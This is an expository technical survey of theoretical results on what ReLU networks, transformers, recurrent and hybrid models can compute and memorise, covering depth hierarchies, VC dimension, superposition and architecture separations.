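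In *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, Safran (2026) proved an earlier lower bound that also applies to networks with more layers. A network with two hidden layers needs width of about n²/8 to compute the maximum of n inputs, whatever its weights. With ℓ hidden layers, the bound is 0.1 times n to the power 1 + 1/(2^(ℓ−1) − 1), so it grows as n^(4/3) for three layers and n^(8/7) for four. The theorem requires n to be large, at least 65,536 for three hidden layers.

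The argument for two hidden layers first rearranges the network so that every first-layer neuron depends on at least two inputs, which at most doubles the width. For each neuron, the proof marks one pair of inputs it depends on. If there are fewer than about n²/4 neurons, more than n²/4 pairs stay unmarked, and by Mantel's theorem some three inputs have no marked pair among them. Every neuron then depends on at least one input outside these three. Setting all the outside inputs to suitable, extremely negative values fixes whether each first-layer neuron is on or off, so the layer is linear in the three inputs. The remaining hidden layer would then have to compute the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible. For deeper networks, Safran uses Turán's theorem to find a larger set of inputs with no marked pairs, removes one layer in the same way, and repeats the argument.

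### Approximate maxima and maxima of bits

All of these results require the right answer at every real input, or at least on a whole cube of inputs. Approximation is much cheaper. For inputs between 0 and 1, a network with two hidden layers can compute

Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ − M · Σⱼ ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ))

for a large number M. The term for the largest input equals that input, and every other term is 0 unless its input is almost tied with the largest. A larger M shrinks the region of near-ties where the sum is wrong, but no finite M removes it. Safran, Reichman and Valiant had shown in 2024 that width of order n² is enough to make the average squared error as small as desired with two hidden layers.

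If the inputs are bits, the maximum is OR, and one neuron computes it exactly as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − … − xₙ).

| Maximum of 12 numbers | Hidden layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact for all real inputs, tournament | 4 | 35 |
| Exact for all real inputs, Zimmermann's construction | 2 | About 4.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Approximate for inputs between 0 and 1 | 2 | 156 |
| Exact for bits | 1 | 1 |

### An exponential gap between successive depths

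One hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so for approximation, extra depth can only help by making the network smaller. In 2016, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved that two hidden layers can give an exponential saving in size over one. Telgarsky's sawtooth function gave a similar saving for networks of growing depth over much shallower ones. But before 2026, nobody had proved an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had two or more hidden layers.

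*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, August 2026) proves such a gap for every pair of successive depths. For each ℓ ≥ 1 and each input dimension d, there is a function with values between 0 and 1 that a network with ℓ + 1 hidden layers and width of order d⁴ computes exactly. Under a particular input distribution, any network with ℓ hidden layers and width at most 2ᵈ/(2dℓ) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 on this function, even if its weights are arbitrarily large.

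The construction of the hard function starts with a tent, h(x) = ReLU(1 − |x₁|), on a cube of side 2. A network without hidden layers computes only linear functions plus a constant, so its mean squared error on the tent is at least 1/12. The next function consists of 2ᵈ tiny copies of this one, placed near the corners of a d-dimensional cube. One extra hidden layer can map every copy back onto the original cube, and the remaining layers then compute the original function.

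A shallower network cannot do this efficiently. Each first-layer neuron bends along one hyperplane, and it affects the shape of the function only on the copies that its hyperplane crosses. If the copies sat exactly at the corners, one hyperplane could cross half of them. Safran therefore moves each copy slightly and makes it so small that no hyperplane crosses more than d. With w neurons, at most wd copies are affected. On all the others the first layer is linear, so the network has effectively lost a layer and must approximate the previous function with what is left. Repeating the copying step ℓ times gives an error of at least

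(1/12) · (1 − wd/2ᵈ)^ℓ.

For d = 20 there are about a million copies, and 1,000 neurons cross at most 20,000 of them, or 2%.

The theorem does not specify the constant in front of d⁴. If the constant were 1, the lower bound for one hidden layer would exceed the width of the deeper network only for d ≥ 24.

### Why the natural-proofs barrier does not apply

Proving the analogous result for threshold circuits would be a major breakthrough. No one has proved even an exponential gap between depth 3 and any larger constant depth for these circuits, and there is a known reason why the usual methods fail for deeper ones.

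Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified this reason in the 1990s. Most proofs of circuit lower bounds find a property that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if a fair share of all functions have the property and an algorithm can test for it quickly, given the function's full table of values. Such a test would distinguish functions with small circuits from random functions. Pseudorandom functions, which cryptography relies on, have small circuits, but no efficient test can distinguish them from random functions. So if a class of circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, no natural proof can show that a function needs more than polynomial size in that class. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can already compute functions that cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom.

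This barrier carries over to ReLU networks under certain conditions. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed that an exponential gap between a ReLU network with five or more hidden layers and a deeper network of constant depth would imply a gap for threshold circuits to which the barrier applies. A gap for networks with three or four hidden layers would settle open problems about threshold circuits of depth 2 or 3. Their proof requires, among other things, that the function not be too steep and that nearly all inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin. Roughly speaking, rounding each input to a few bits then changes the output little, so the problem becomes one about Boolean circuits.

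Safran's inputs violate the condition on distance. The copies have to be smaller than the cube by a factor of 2 to the power d³, up to a constant in the exponent. Stretching the function until its slope is at most 1 puts all the inputs exponentially far from the origin, and shrinking them back would make the function exponentially steep. For d = 24, d³ is 13,824, while a 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits. The theorem is therefore about networks that compute with real numbers at extreme precision, and it has no known consequence for threshold circuits. Whether a similar gap exists at ordinary scales is open.

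### Exact gaps at ordinary scales

For exact computation, Safran found an exponential gap in width between two and three hidden layers, using a function of ordinary scale. The function is defined on the cube from −1 to 1 in each of d dimensions, has values between 0 and 1, and has slope at most 2√d. Three hidden layers compute it with widths of order d⁴, 2d and 1. With two hidden layers, the first needs at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons, which is about 18 million for d = 30.

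The function is a slightly distorted version of ReLU(1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|). Near each of 2^(d−1) special points, it contains a copy of max(0, x, y), which one hidden layer cannot reproduce. Each point must therefore lie exactly where some first-layer neuron bends, and the distortion ensures that no hyperplane passes through more than d of the points. By the theorem of Brunck and colleagues, a network with two hidden layers can represent this function, so the third layer reduces the number of neurons needed but is not required to represent it. The bound does not rule out a small network with two hidden layers that approximates the function closely.

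Requiring exact real outputs can also create a gap between deep and shallow networks when the inputs are bits. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* gives functions of n bits that a ReLU network of depth n + 1 and constant width computes exactly, while any network of depth D and width w that does so must satisfy w^D ≥ c · 2ⁿ for some constant c > 0. Polynomial width therefore requires depth at least proportional to n/log n. The gap disappears if an exponentially small error is allowed, because a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can then compute the output's binary digits. A ReLU network of constant depth and polynomial width can simulate that circuit and add up the digits, weighted by place value.

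## Parameters, neurons and bits: how much a network can store and compute

The results on maxima allow weights of any precision, and a single number with enough digits can hold as much information as a large table. Constructions that use such numbers, like the one that packs k symbols into one vector, can therefore look smaller than they are, so it helps to count bits as well. A network whose parameters take up K bits in total has at most 2ᴷ different settings, so it cannot do a task that requires more than 2ᴷ different behaviours. For several tasks, the best known construction uses close to the minimum number of bits.

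### Memorising with one neuron per example

A network memorises N labelled examples if it gives each of the N inputs its own label. The labels may be arbitrary, so there is no rule that would save work. The plain construction picks a direction in which the inputs have different positions z₁ < z₂ < … < z_N and computes

f(z) = y₁ + a₁ReLU(z − z₁) + a₂ReLU(z − z₂) + … + a_{N−1}ReLU(z − z_{N−1}).

At z₂ only the first neuron is on, so we can choose a₁ to make f(z₂) equal the second label. We then choose a₂ to match the third label, and so on. This construction uses N − 1 neurons and about 2N parameters, or two million for N = 1,000,000.

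Until 2020, every known construction for memorizing N examples needed at least on the order of N parameters. Sejun Park and others then reduced this to about N^(2/3), or 10,000 parameters for a million examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir lowered it to about √N, or 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021).

### Reading labels out of a weight's digits

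Their network first maps the inputs to points on a line that are at least 2 apart. It then divides the points into groups and stores two long whole numbers for each group. One strings together the binary positions of the group's points, and the other strings together their labels. Suppose that a group has points at 3, 6, 9 and 14 with the labels 1, 0, 0 and 1. The two numbers are

0011 0110 1001 1110 and 1001.

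For the input 9, the network reads four digits of the first number at a time and compares them with the input. The third block matches, so it outputs the third digit of the second number, which is 0. The network extracts the digits with the same kind of folding that computes parity in logarithmic depth.

A million examples could be split into 1,000 groups of 1,000. Finding the right group takes a few parameters per group, and reading through a group takes a few layers per example. Every group uses the same reading layers, so the total number of parameters is a multiple of 1,000 + 1,000 instead of 1,000 × 1,000. Reading one position takes a number of layers proportional to its number of digits, so Vardi and colleagues use more, smaller groups, about 4,500 groups of 224, to balance the parameters used for finding a group and for reading it.

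In the simple version, each label number has 1,000 binary digits, one for each example in its group. The network has about 1,000 parameters, a thousandth as many as the plain construction, but each holds about 1,000 bits, so the total is again about a million bits, one for each label. No network can store the labels in fewer bits, because there are 2ᴺ ways to label N inputs with 0s and 1s, and each needs its own setting of the weights. W parameters of B bits each can therefore memorise N examples only if W·B is at least N.

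| Bits per parameter | Fewest parameters for 1,000,000 binary labels |
|---|---|
| 8 | 125,000 |
| 16 | 62,500 |
| 32 | 31,250 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |

Vardi and colleagues show that, for any B up to √N, a network can memorize N points with N/B parameters of B bits each, up to logarithmic factors. At the precision of real hardware, bit extraction therefore reduces the parameter count by at most a constant factor.

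### VC dimension

Counting bits alone would still allow a network with 100 parameters of 10,000 bits each. A second argument, which holds even for weights of unlimited precision, rules this out.

The argument uses the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. A class of networks shatters a set of inputs if changing only the weights can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no labels for those inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. For example, the rule "answer yes if z > b", with adjustable b, has VC dimension 1. It can give a single point either label, but it can't answer yes to the smaller of two points and no to the larger.

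Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum proved in 1995 that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters is at most proportional to W². If the inputs are fixed and we know which neurons are on for each of them, the output is a polynomial in the weights. The number of possible on-off patterns is limited, and so is the number of sign patterns that polynomials of limited degree can have, so the network cannot produce all 2ᴺ labellings of N inputs once N exceeds a constant multiple of W². A network that can memorise every set of N examples must be able to produce all 2ᴺ labellings of some N inputs, so it needs at least on the order of √N parameters. The construction by Vardi and colleagues needs on the order of √(N log N), which is larger by a factor of √(log N), or about 4.5 for a million examples. They prove that this factor is necessary if the number of possible labels grows like a power of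 N.

The saving requires depth. A network with W parameters and L layers has VC dimension at most on the order of WL log W, and Vardi and colleagues match this bound by memorizing N examples with about N/L parameters, for any L up to √N. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) shows that width times depth must be about √N. A network with 10 layers of width 100, or about 100,000 parameters, could thus memorize a million examples.

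All of these constructions assume that the inputs are at least some distance δ apart. The number of parameters grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but some such assumption is unavoidable. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that memorising N arbitrary distinct points takes at least (N − 1)/2 parameters, and Jonathan Siegel showed in 2024 that on the order of N are necessary when δ is exponentially small in N. Whether gradient descent can find a memorising network with far fewer than N parameters is an open question.

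### Memorising sequences with a transformer

A transformer can memorise one label for each of N sequences with about √N parameters, almost regardless of the sequence length n. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, construct one with width 14 and a single attention layer that only computes an average.

A feedforward network turns each token into a number. If *a* becomes 1 and *b* becomes 10, then *aab* sums to 12 and *abb* to 21, so the average identifies the sequence. To tell N sequences apart, the network needs to count at most N different tokens and can map the rest to zero. A second feedforward network combines the average with the last token and looks up the label by bit extraction. Longer sequences need hardly any more parameters because all positions share the same weights. A feedforward network that takes all n tokens as input at once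 needs separate weights for each position. The model has no position vectors, so it must give the same label to any two sequences that have the same last token and differ only in the order of the others.

The lower bound uses sequences that repeat a single token. Whatever the attention weights, averaging identical vectors returns the same vector, so on these inputs the transformer acts as a feedforward network, and the bound of order √N for such networks applies.

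If every token in N sequences of n tokens needs its own label, there are nN labels, and about √(nN) parameters are enough. For 10,000 sequences of 100 tokens, that is about 1,000 parameters, compared with 100 for one label per sequence. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that this number is optimal up to logarithmic factors for hard attention. It is not known whether fewer would be enough for softmax attention.

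*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) measures capacity in trained models. It looks for the narrowest one-layer transformer that reaches 100% accuracy on a fixed dataset, and for the largest dataset that a fixed model can memorise. Both results depend on the learning rate, weight decay and training schedule, and poor choices can stop a model from memorising a dataset that it has room for. Measured capacity is therefore only a lower bound on true capacity.

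### The VC dimension of transformers

For transformers with hard attention, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, found the VC dimension almost exactly. With L layers, W parameters and inputs of length T, it is

at most of order LW log(TW), and at least of order LW log(TW/L).

With 12 layers, a million parameters and 1,000 tokens, the two logarithms are about 30 and 26, so the formulas differ only slightly, apart from their unstated constants.

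The upper bound extends the argument for ReLU networks. With hard attention, once we know which positions have the highest scores, the output is again a polynomial in the weights. Determining those positions takes one comparison for each query and each pair of positions, or on the order of T³ comparisons per head. Only the logarithm of that number enters the bound, so the input length T has little effect on it.

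The proof of the lower bound puts a lookup table in the input. With T = 9, eight of the positions can hold the strings 000 through 111. In three examples, the network must output the first, second and third digit, respectively, of the string whose address is stored in its weights. The weights need only contain the address 5 to produce the labels 1, 0 and 1, because 101 is 5 in binary. With T = 1,025, one address sets ten labels.

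Attention finds address r by giving position t the score 2rt − t², which is highest at the whole number closest to r. For r = 5.2, positions 4, 5 and 6 score 25.6, 27 and 26.4. The small offset in r is deliberate, because its digits contain the next address. After each lookup, the feedforward network subtracts the current address and multiplies the remainder by 2T to get the next one. L layers can therefore read L addresses from one number, but the weights need many digits.

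The VC dimension also determines how many training examples are needed to guarantee that a model that fits them does well on new data. Yang, Srebro and Li extend this to models that write T′ intermediate tokens before answering and see those tokens in training. The number of examples these models need grows only with the logarithm of T + T′, and no training method can do substantially better than fitting every written token.

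These bounds do not cover softmax. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, proved that a softmax transformer of fixed size has VC dimension at most of order n⁴ on inputs of length n, even with exact real numbers. The exponent is 4 because the attention scores use n² exponential functions, one for each pair of positions, and the theorem used in the proof gives a bound that depends on the square of the number of exponentials. The paper's lower bound is only of order n, so the true value could be far below n⁴. The lower bound does not show that softmax is more powerful than hard attention, because it lets the position vectors change with the labelling, whereas Yang, Srebro and Li keep them fixed.

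The bound still proves that some functions are impossible. If a function on strings of length n over six symbols depends only on how often each symbol occurs, its value can be chosen independently for each of roughly n⁵/120 combinations of counts. This number exceeds any constant multiple of n⁴ once n is large enough, so softmax transformers of a fixed size cannot compute all such functions. The proof does not rely on any conjecture about circuits, and it holds even if the weights differ for every length. But it shows only that an impossible function exists, without identifying one.

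### Nested brackets in a recurrent network

A recurrent network is limited by the memory it carries as it reads. In a simple recurrent network, this memory is a vector of d numbers, called hidden units, which the network updates after each symbol. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) asked how many hidden units such a network needs to generate correctly nested brackets of k types, at most m deep. At each step, the network has to give a reasonable probability to every symbol that may come next and almost none to the others. The researchers chose this task because sentences in natural languages rarely embed clauses in the middle of other clauses more than three deep.

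The network must remember which brackets are still open, and in what order. With k = 16 types and depth m = 4, there are

1 + 16 + 256 + 4,096 + 65,536 = 69,905

possible lists of open brackets. A network could use one unit for each list. The best earlier general construction for finite automata needs only about the square root of the number of states, or k^(m/2), which is 256 here.

Hewitt and colleagues instead treat the hidden units as a stack with m slots, one for each open bracket. An opening bracket moves every entry down one slot and takes the first, and a closing bracket moves every entry up. A simple recurrent network updates its memory with a single matrix, so it can't switch between the two moves. It computes both in separate halves of the vector, and the new symbol turns off the wrong half. An LSTM can control the stack with its gates, so it needs only half as many units.

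With one unit per bracket type in each slot, this takes 2mk = 128 units. Writing the type in binary takes fewer. Sixteen types need four binary digits, and with some extra units to make the code easy to read, each slot takes 3⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 = 11 units. With four slots in each of the two halves, the total is 88.

| Construction | Units | k = 16, m = 4 | k = 100,000, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per list of open brackets | About kᵐ | 69,905 | About 10¹⁵ |
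| Earlier general construction | About k^(m/2) | 256 | About 32 million |
| Stack, one unit per type | 2mk | 128 | 600,000 |
| Stack, binary codes | 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2m | 88 | 300 |
| Stack, binary codes, LSTM | 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m | 44 | 150 |

The matching lower bound comes from counting states. If two different lists of four open brackets led to the same hidden vector, the network would make the same predictions after both, even though the lists need different sequences of closing brackets. The 65,536 lists of depth four therefore need 65,536 different vectors, which takes 16 bits. In general, d units with p bits each have 2^(dp) states, so d must be at least (m log₂ k)/p. This bound holds for any way of updating the memory, even one that no neural network could carry out.

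For a fixed number of bits per unit, the construction is thus optimal up to a constant factor. That constant is not small in the example, where 88 units need to hold only 16 bits of information. The gap between the earlier construction and the limit grows exponentially with depth. If precision is unlimited, the bound on d disappears, because one unit with enough digits could store the whole stack.

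Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of roughly the sizes their theory suggests. In these experiments, which they call preliminary, the LSTMs generalized well to longer strings for a range of k and m.

### More features than neurons

Interpretability researchers often describe a layer's activity as a list of features, such as whether a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Networks seem to have many more features than neurons, a phenomenon called superposition. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an active feature adds a positive multiple of its direction to the layer's activations.

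Superposition takes few dimensions if a network only has to store features, because a space of n dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. If only a few features are active at once, their directions barely interfere, and a dot product with a feature's direction shows whether that feature is active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features as sums of directions from reading each one off linearly, and finds that both are possible for exponentially many features.

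Computing new features from old ones is harder. The standard test is to compute the AND of pairs of features. One neuron can compute one AND, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair this way takes m(m−1)/2 neurons for m inputs, or 499,500 for 1,000 inputs.

### Sharing neurons between ANDs

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use each neuron for many pairs of features. Each neuron sums a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it is on only if at least two of its inputs are active. To read off the AND of features 1 and 2, one averages the neurons that have both as inputs.

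Suppose four neurons have the subsets {1, 2, 5}, {1, 2, 8}, {1, 2, 9} and {1, 2, 14}. If only features 1 and 2 are active, all four neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If only features 1 and 5 are active, the first neuron outputs 1 and the others output 0, so the average is 1/4, although the right answer is 0. With enough neurons for each pair, a stray feature affects a small enough share of them that the error falls below any chosen ε.

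The number of neurons needed is of order 1/ε² times a power of log m, which is exponentially fewer than one neuron per pair. But the power is large, and the proof sketch uses on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons. Even without the 1/ε² factor and with a constant of 1, this is about 100 million neurons for 1,000 inputs, and the count is below one neuron per pair only for more than 100,000 inputs.

Here each input has its own neuron. If the inputs are in superposition, the construction needs about √m neurons. In a network with many layers, the small errors of one layer feed into the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each layer of ANDs with a layer that shrinks the errors. This correction works only for up to about d^(3/2) features in d neurons, so a circuit with m gates per layer needs about m^(2/3) neurons per layer and twice as many layers as the circuit.

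A wide enough layer with random weights provably allows the AND of every pair of its input features to be read off. Finding a feature in a network's activations with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that feature.

### The limit of about n² computed features

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bound in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Their task is to compute a chosen list of m′ ANDs, with the outputs in a given order. The same architecture must be able to compute every possible list when given suitable parameters, so the parameters must contain enough information to specify the list. With 10,000 inputs there are about 50 million pairs, so specifying one output takes nearly 26 bits and specifying 10,000 takes about 256,000. In general, the parameters need on the order of m′ log m′ bits.

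A network with a fixed number of layers, each an n × n matrix, and a fixed number of bits per parameter holds on the order of n² bits. It therefore needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ features, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Ignoring an unstated constant factor, the limit for 10,000 neurons is about 7.5 million features, although the same neurons could represent exponentially many.

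The construction for all pairs uses far fewer neurons than the bound allows, but doesn't contradict it. Computing all pairs is a single task, so the weights don't have to encode which task was chosen. The choice of which ANDs to use is made in the weights that read them off, which the neuron count leaves out. Adler and Shavit, by contrast, require the outputs to end up in superposition in n neurons, so that the next layer can use them.

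They also nearly reached the limit with a network of order √m′ · log m′ neurons. The network gives each output AND its own random set of neurons and sends both inputs of the AND to all of them. Each neuron subtracts 1 from the sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU, so its output is positive only if both inputs are active. The sets overlap a little, which adds noise. Averaging over each set reduces the noise, and a threshold then removes the rest, so every value is exactly 0 or 1 before the next stage.

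This works if no input takes part in too many ANDs. Inputs that appear in more than m′^(1/4) outputs would add too much noise to the neurons, so the network handles them separately with codes attached to the inputs, which is closer to the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. All the steps combine into a fixed number of n × n matrices.

| Task and construction | Neurons, ignoring logarithms | Errors |
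|---|---|---|
| m′ chosen ANDs, one neuron each | m′ | None |
| All pairs, separate inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | 1/ε² | Up to ε per output |
| All pairs, inputs in superposition (Hänni and colleagues) | √m/ε² | Up to ε per output |
| Deep circuit with m gates per layer (Hänni and colleagues) | m^(2/3) | Fails on a negligible share of inputs |
| m′ chosen ANDs, all in superposition (Adler and Shavit) | √m′ | None |
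| Lower bound for m′ chosen ANDs | √m′ | May fail on a fixed share of inputs below one half |

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the higher capacity of Adler and Shavit's network to the threshold after each stage. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review that compares the published bounds, finds that the difference between exact and approximate outputs does not explain all the gaps between those bounds. The encoding and sparsity of the inputs and the need to chain layers together also matter.

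### Sparsity, order and error

The constructions depend heavily on sparsity. Adler and Shavit's basic version allows two active inputs at a time, and allowing v of them multiplies the number of neurons by about v · 2ᵛ · log m. For v = 20, the factor v · 2ᵛ alone is about 21 million. Some sparsity assumption is probably necessary, because a single layer that computed these ANDs for arbitrary inputs with far fewer than m′/log m′ neurons would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. This is the standard assumption that no algorithm can find a perpendicular pair in a large set of 0-1 vectors much faster than checking all pairs.

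The lower bound holds even if only two inputs are ever active, but it is strongest when the order of the outputs matters. If the outputs can be in any order, the bound on the parameters falls to about m′ · log(m(m−1)/(2m′)) bits, or to about m′ bits if the network may make errors. As with memorisation, using more bits per parameter would reduce the number of neurons that the bound requires, but not the total number of bits.

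The number of dimensions a network needs can also depend on how errors are counted. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds the exact number of dimensions at which a single layer of threshold gates starts to work when it reads random sparse inputs through random feature directions. Making the expected number of wrong outputs vanish can take more dimensions than making all outputs correct with high probability. This is because many gates read the same features, so a rare bad input can spoil many outputs at once. If one input in a million causes ten million errors, the layer is almost always perfect but makes ten errors per input on average. These results are sharper than the earlier bounds, but they cover only this random layer, so the gap of √(log m′) for general networks remains.

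### Superposition in small trained networks

Adler and Shavit's construction gives each output its own set of neurons. They report that later work with Dan Alistarh found the same method in small networks trained by gradient descent. But in *Compressed Computation* (2025), a small network trained to compute all pairwise ANDs learned a dense circuit, in which every neuron contributes to every output, instead of using sparse random subsets of neurons as in the theory.

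Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a layer of 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, which would ordinarily take 100 neurons. With a loss based on the fourth power of the error, the network appeared to compute all 100. It encoded each feature in a few neurons and decoded the result with an approximate inverse of the encoding matrix. The usual squared error did not lead to this solution. The fourth power penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, so ignoring some of the features leads to a high loss. One hundred features is still far below the limit of about n²/log n for n neurons, which would be several hundred for 50 neurons.

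## Separations between architectures and the assumptions beneath them

The separations so far compared kinds of transformer, such as encoders with decoders and models with and without blank tokens. Recurrent networks differ more fundamentally. A recurrent network has to fit everything it will need later into a hidden state of fixed size, whereas a transformer keeps a vector for every position and can return to any of them. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, while a recurrent network takes a step for every symbol. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) proved in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, without relying on any conjecture, that each design can do a task at small size that the other cannot. Many other limits on architectures rest on conjectures, and in October 2026 two of the most widely used conjectures turned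 out to be false.

### Index lookup favours attention

In the index lookup task, the input is N symbols followed by a position p, and the output is the symbol at that position. For *cabba* and p = 3, the answer is *b*.

One attention layer is enough. Every position i gets a code vector T(i), and the number p at the end gets the code T(p). Codes with a single 1 would need N entries, but if the codes may overlap slightly, on the order of log N entries are enough. Bhattamishra and colleagues use codes whose dot product is at least 3/4 for equal numbers and at most 1/4 for different ones. The last position multiplies T(p) by a factor η to get its query, so position p scores at least 3η/4 and every other position at most η/4. Softmax then gives position p a weight of at least

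1 / (1 + N · exp(−η/2)),

which is 3/4 if η = 2 ln(3N), or about 16 for N = 1,000. The values hold the symbols in binary. In the weighted average, each digit is at least 3/4 if the correct digit is 1 and at most 1/4 if it is 0, so the feedforward network can round it.

A recurrent network reads all N bits before it reaches p, the position of the bit it must output. If two different strings led to the same hidden state, the network would give the same answer for both and be wrong on one of them whenever p is a position where they differ. The 2ᴺ strings therefore need 2ᴺ different states, so a state of m numbers with b bits each must satisfy mb ≥ N. This holds for any update rule, so the bound covers LSTMs, Mamba and attention without softmax.

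This comparison counts only parameters. The transformer also stores a vector for each of the N positions while it runs, which takes more than N bits, so the recurrent network needs no more working memory than the transformer. Bhattamishra and colleagues reply that researchers usually compare models with the same number of parameters.

### Bounded nesting favours recurrence

To recognize balanced strings of round and square brackets with at most two open at any time, a recurrent network only has to track the ordered list of open brackets. There are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible lists, plus one state for strings that have already broken a rule, so three bits of memory are enough at any string length.

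A one-layer transformer needs a size that grows with N. The proof divides the string between two people, Alice, who has the symbols at odd positions, and Bob, who has those at even positions. The output of an attention head is a ratio of two sums over all positions, so Alice and Bob can each add up their own terms and exchange the totals. They first exchange their highest scores and subtract the larger one from all scores, which keeps the exponentials in range. For H heads of width m and b bits per number, exchanging 3mH(b + log N) bits is enough to compute the transformer's output.

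But deciding whether the brackets are valid takes at least N − 1 bits of messages. After every odd position of a valid string, exactly one bracket is open, because the number of open brackets is odd and at most two. The next two symbols either open and close an inner bracket, or close the open bracket and start a new one. The new bracket can be either of two types, so there are four options for each such pair of symbols. With two choices for the first symbol, there are 2 · 4^(N/2−1) = 2^(N−1) valid strings of even length N.

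Take any two of them and exchange Bob's halves. At least one of the results is invalid, because every matching pair has one bracket with Alice and the other with Bob. For example,[] and ([]) become () and. If two valid strings produced the same messages, the strings with exchanged halves would produce them too, and Alice and Bob would accept both. Each valid string therefore needs its own sequence of messages, which takes N − 1 bits. It follows that

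mH ≥ (N − 1) / (3(b + log N)).

This kind of argument stops working at two layers. A two-layer transformer of logarithmic width can check whether the two halves of a string are equal by comparing each position in the second half with its counterpart in the first, then averaging the results in the second layer. If Alice holds one half and Bob the other, they need to exchange on the order of N bits for the same check, so no short exchange of messages can simulate two layers. Two-layer transformers can also recognise brackets with bounded nesting. The argument therefore separates recurrent networks only from single-layer transformers. Claims that recurrent networks can do more than deeper transformers need either a conjecture or a restriction on precision.

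### Hybrids and state-based recall

Hybrid models mix both kinds of layer. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained a model of 7 billion parameters with three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and proved that such mixtures can do tasks that neither kind of layer can do alone. Their recurrent layers, a type called Gated DeltaNet, keep a matrix S and update it at every symbol:

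Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ.

The layer computes the numbers α and β, which lie between 0 and 1, and the vectors k and v from the current position's vector, and k has length 1. If α and β round to 1 and k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix in brackets is

(0 1; 1 0),

which swaps two columns of S. Without the factor 2, which several earlier models lack, it would be (½ ½; ½ ½), which averages the columns and loses track of which was which. With a longer k, the layer can swap any two of five columns, and so it can follow permutations of five objects. Because the update is linear, hardware can combine many steps in a tree instead of waiting for each one to finish.

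State-based recall is the task that separates the architectures. The input is a string of bits, five pointers to positions in it, and a list of pointer swaps. The output is the bit that the first pointer points to after the swaps. For example, with the bits 0110100 and the pointers 4, 2, 7, 1 and 5, swapping the first two pointers and then the first and third puts 7 in first place, so the answer is the seventh bit, 0. A program that reassigns variables and then uses one of them to index a list poses the same problem.

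A hybrid model can carry out the swaps in its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention, or it can fetch all five bits first and swap those. Recurrent layers alone fail because the task contains index lookup, and this result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. Attention layers alone would have to compose swaps of five objects, which by Barrington's theorem is as hard as any problem in NC1, so they fail only if TC0 is smaller than NC1.

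Padding extends the hybrids' advantage from one task to a whole class of problems. Barrington's theorem reduces any problem in NC1 to composing a list of permutations. With polynomially many blank tokens, attention can produce this list and the recurrent layers can compose it. Padded hybrids can therefore solve every problem in a highly uniform version of NC1, including evaluating Boolean formulas, while padded transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0.

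### Shorter scratchpads without a conjecture

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) removes the need for the conjecture by restricting the model to constant precision. The input is n bits followed by a position j, and the model must answer "yes" if exactly one of these is true: bit j is 1, or the n bits contain an odd number of ones. For 1011 and j = 2, the answer is "yes" because bit 2 is 0 and the string has three ones.

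One Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers solve the task using vectors of length O(log n) and no intermediate tokens. The recurrent layer tracks the parity, the first attention layer finds j, and the second fetches the bit. Steifer follows the design of Qwen3-Next, whose recurrent layers lack the factor 2, and works around this by writing every input bit twice. The first copy of a 1 moves the state to an intermediate value, and the second completes the swap.

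The two impossibility proofs reuse familiar arguments:

- **Attention only.** At constant precision, if more than a fixed number of positions have positive weight before normalisation, every weight rounds to zero. Each head thus depends on a bounded number of positions, and AC0 circuits can compute the next token. A larger circuit can try every possible scratchpad in parallel and check which one the model would write. With S written tokens from an alphabet of g symbols, there are about g^S scratchpads. If the first bit is 0 and j = 1, the task is just parity, which needs exponentially large circuits by Håstad's theorem. S must therefore grow at least as fast as some power of the input length.
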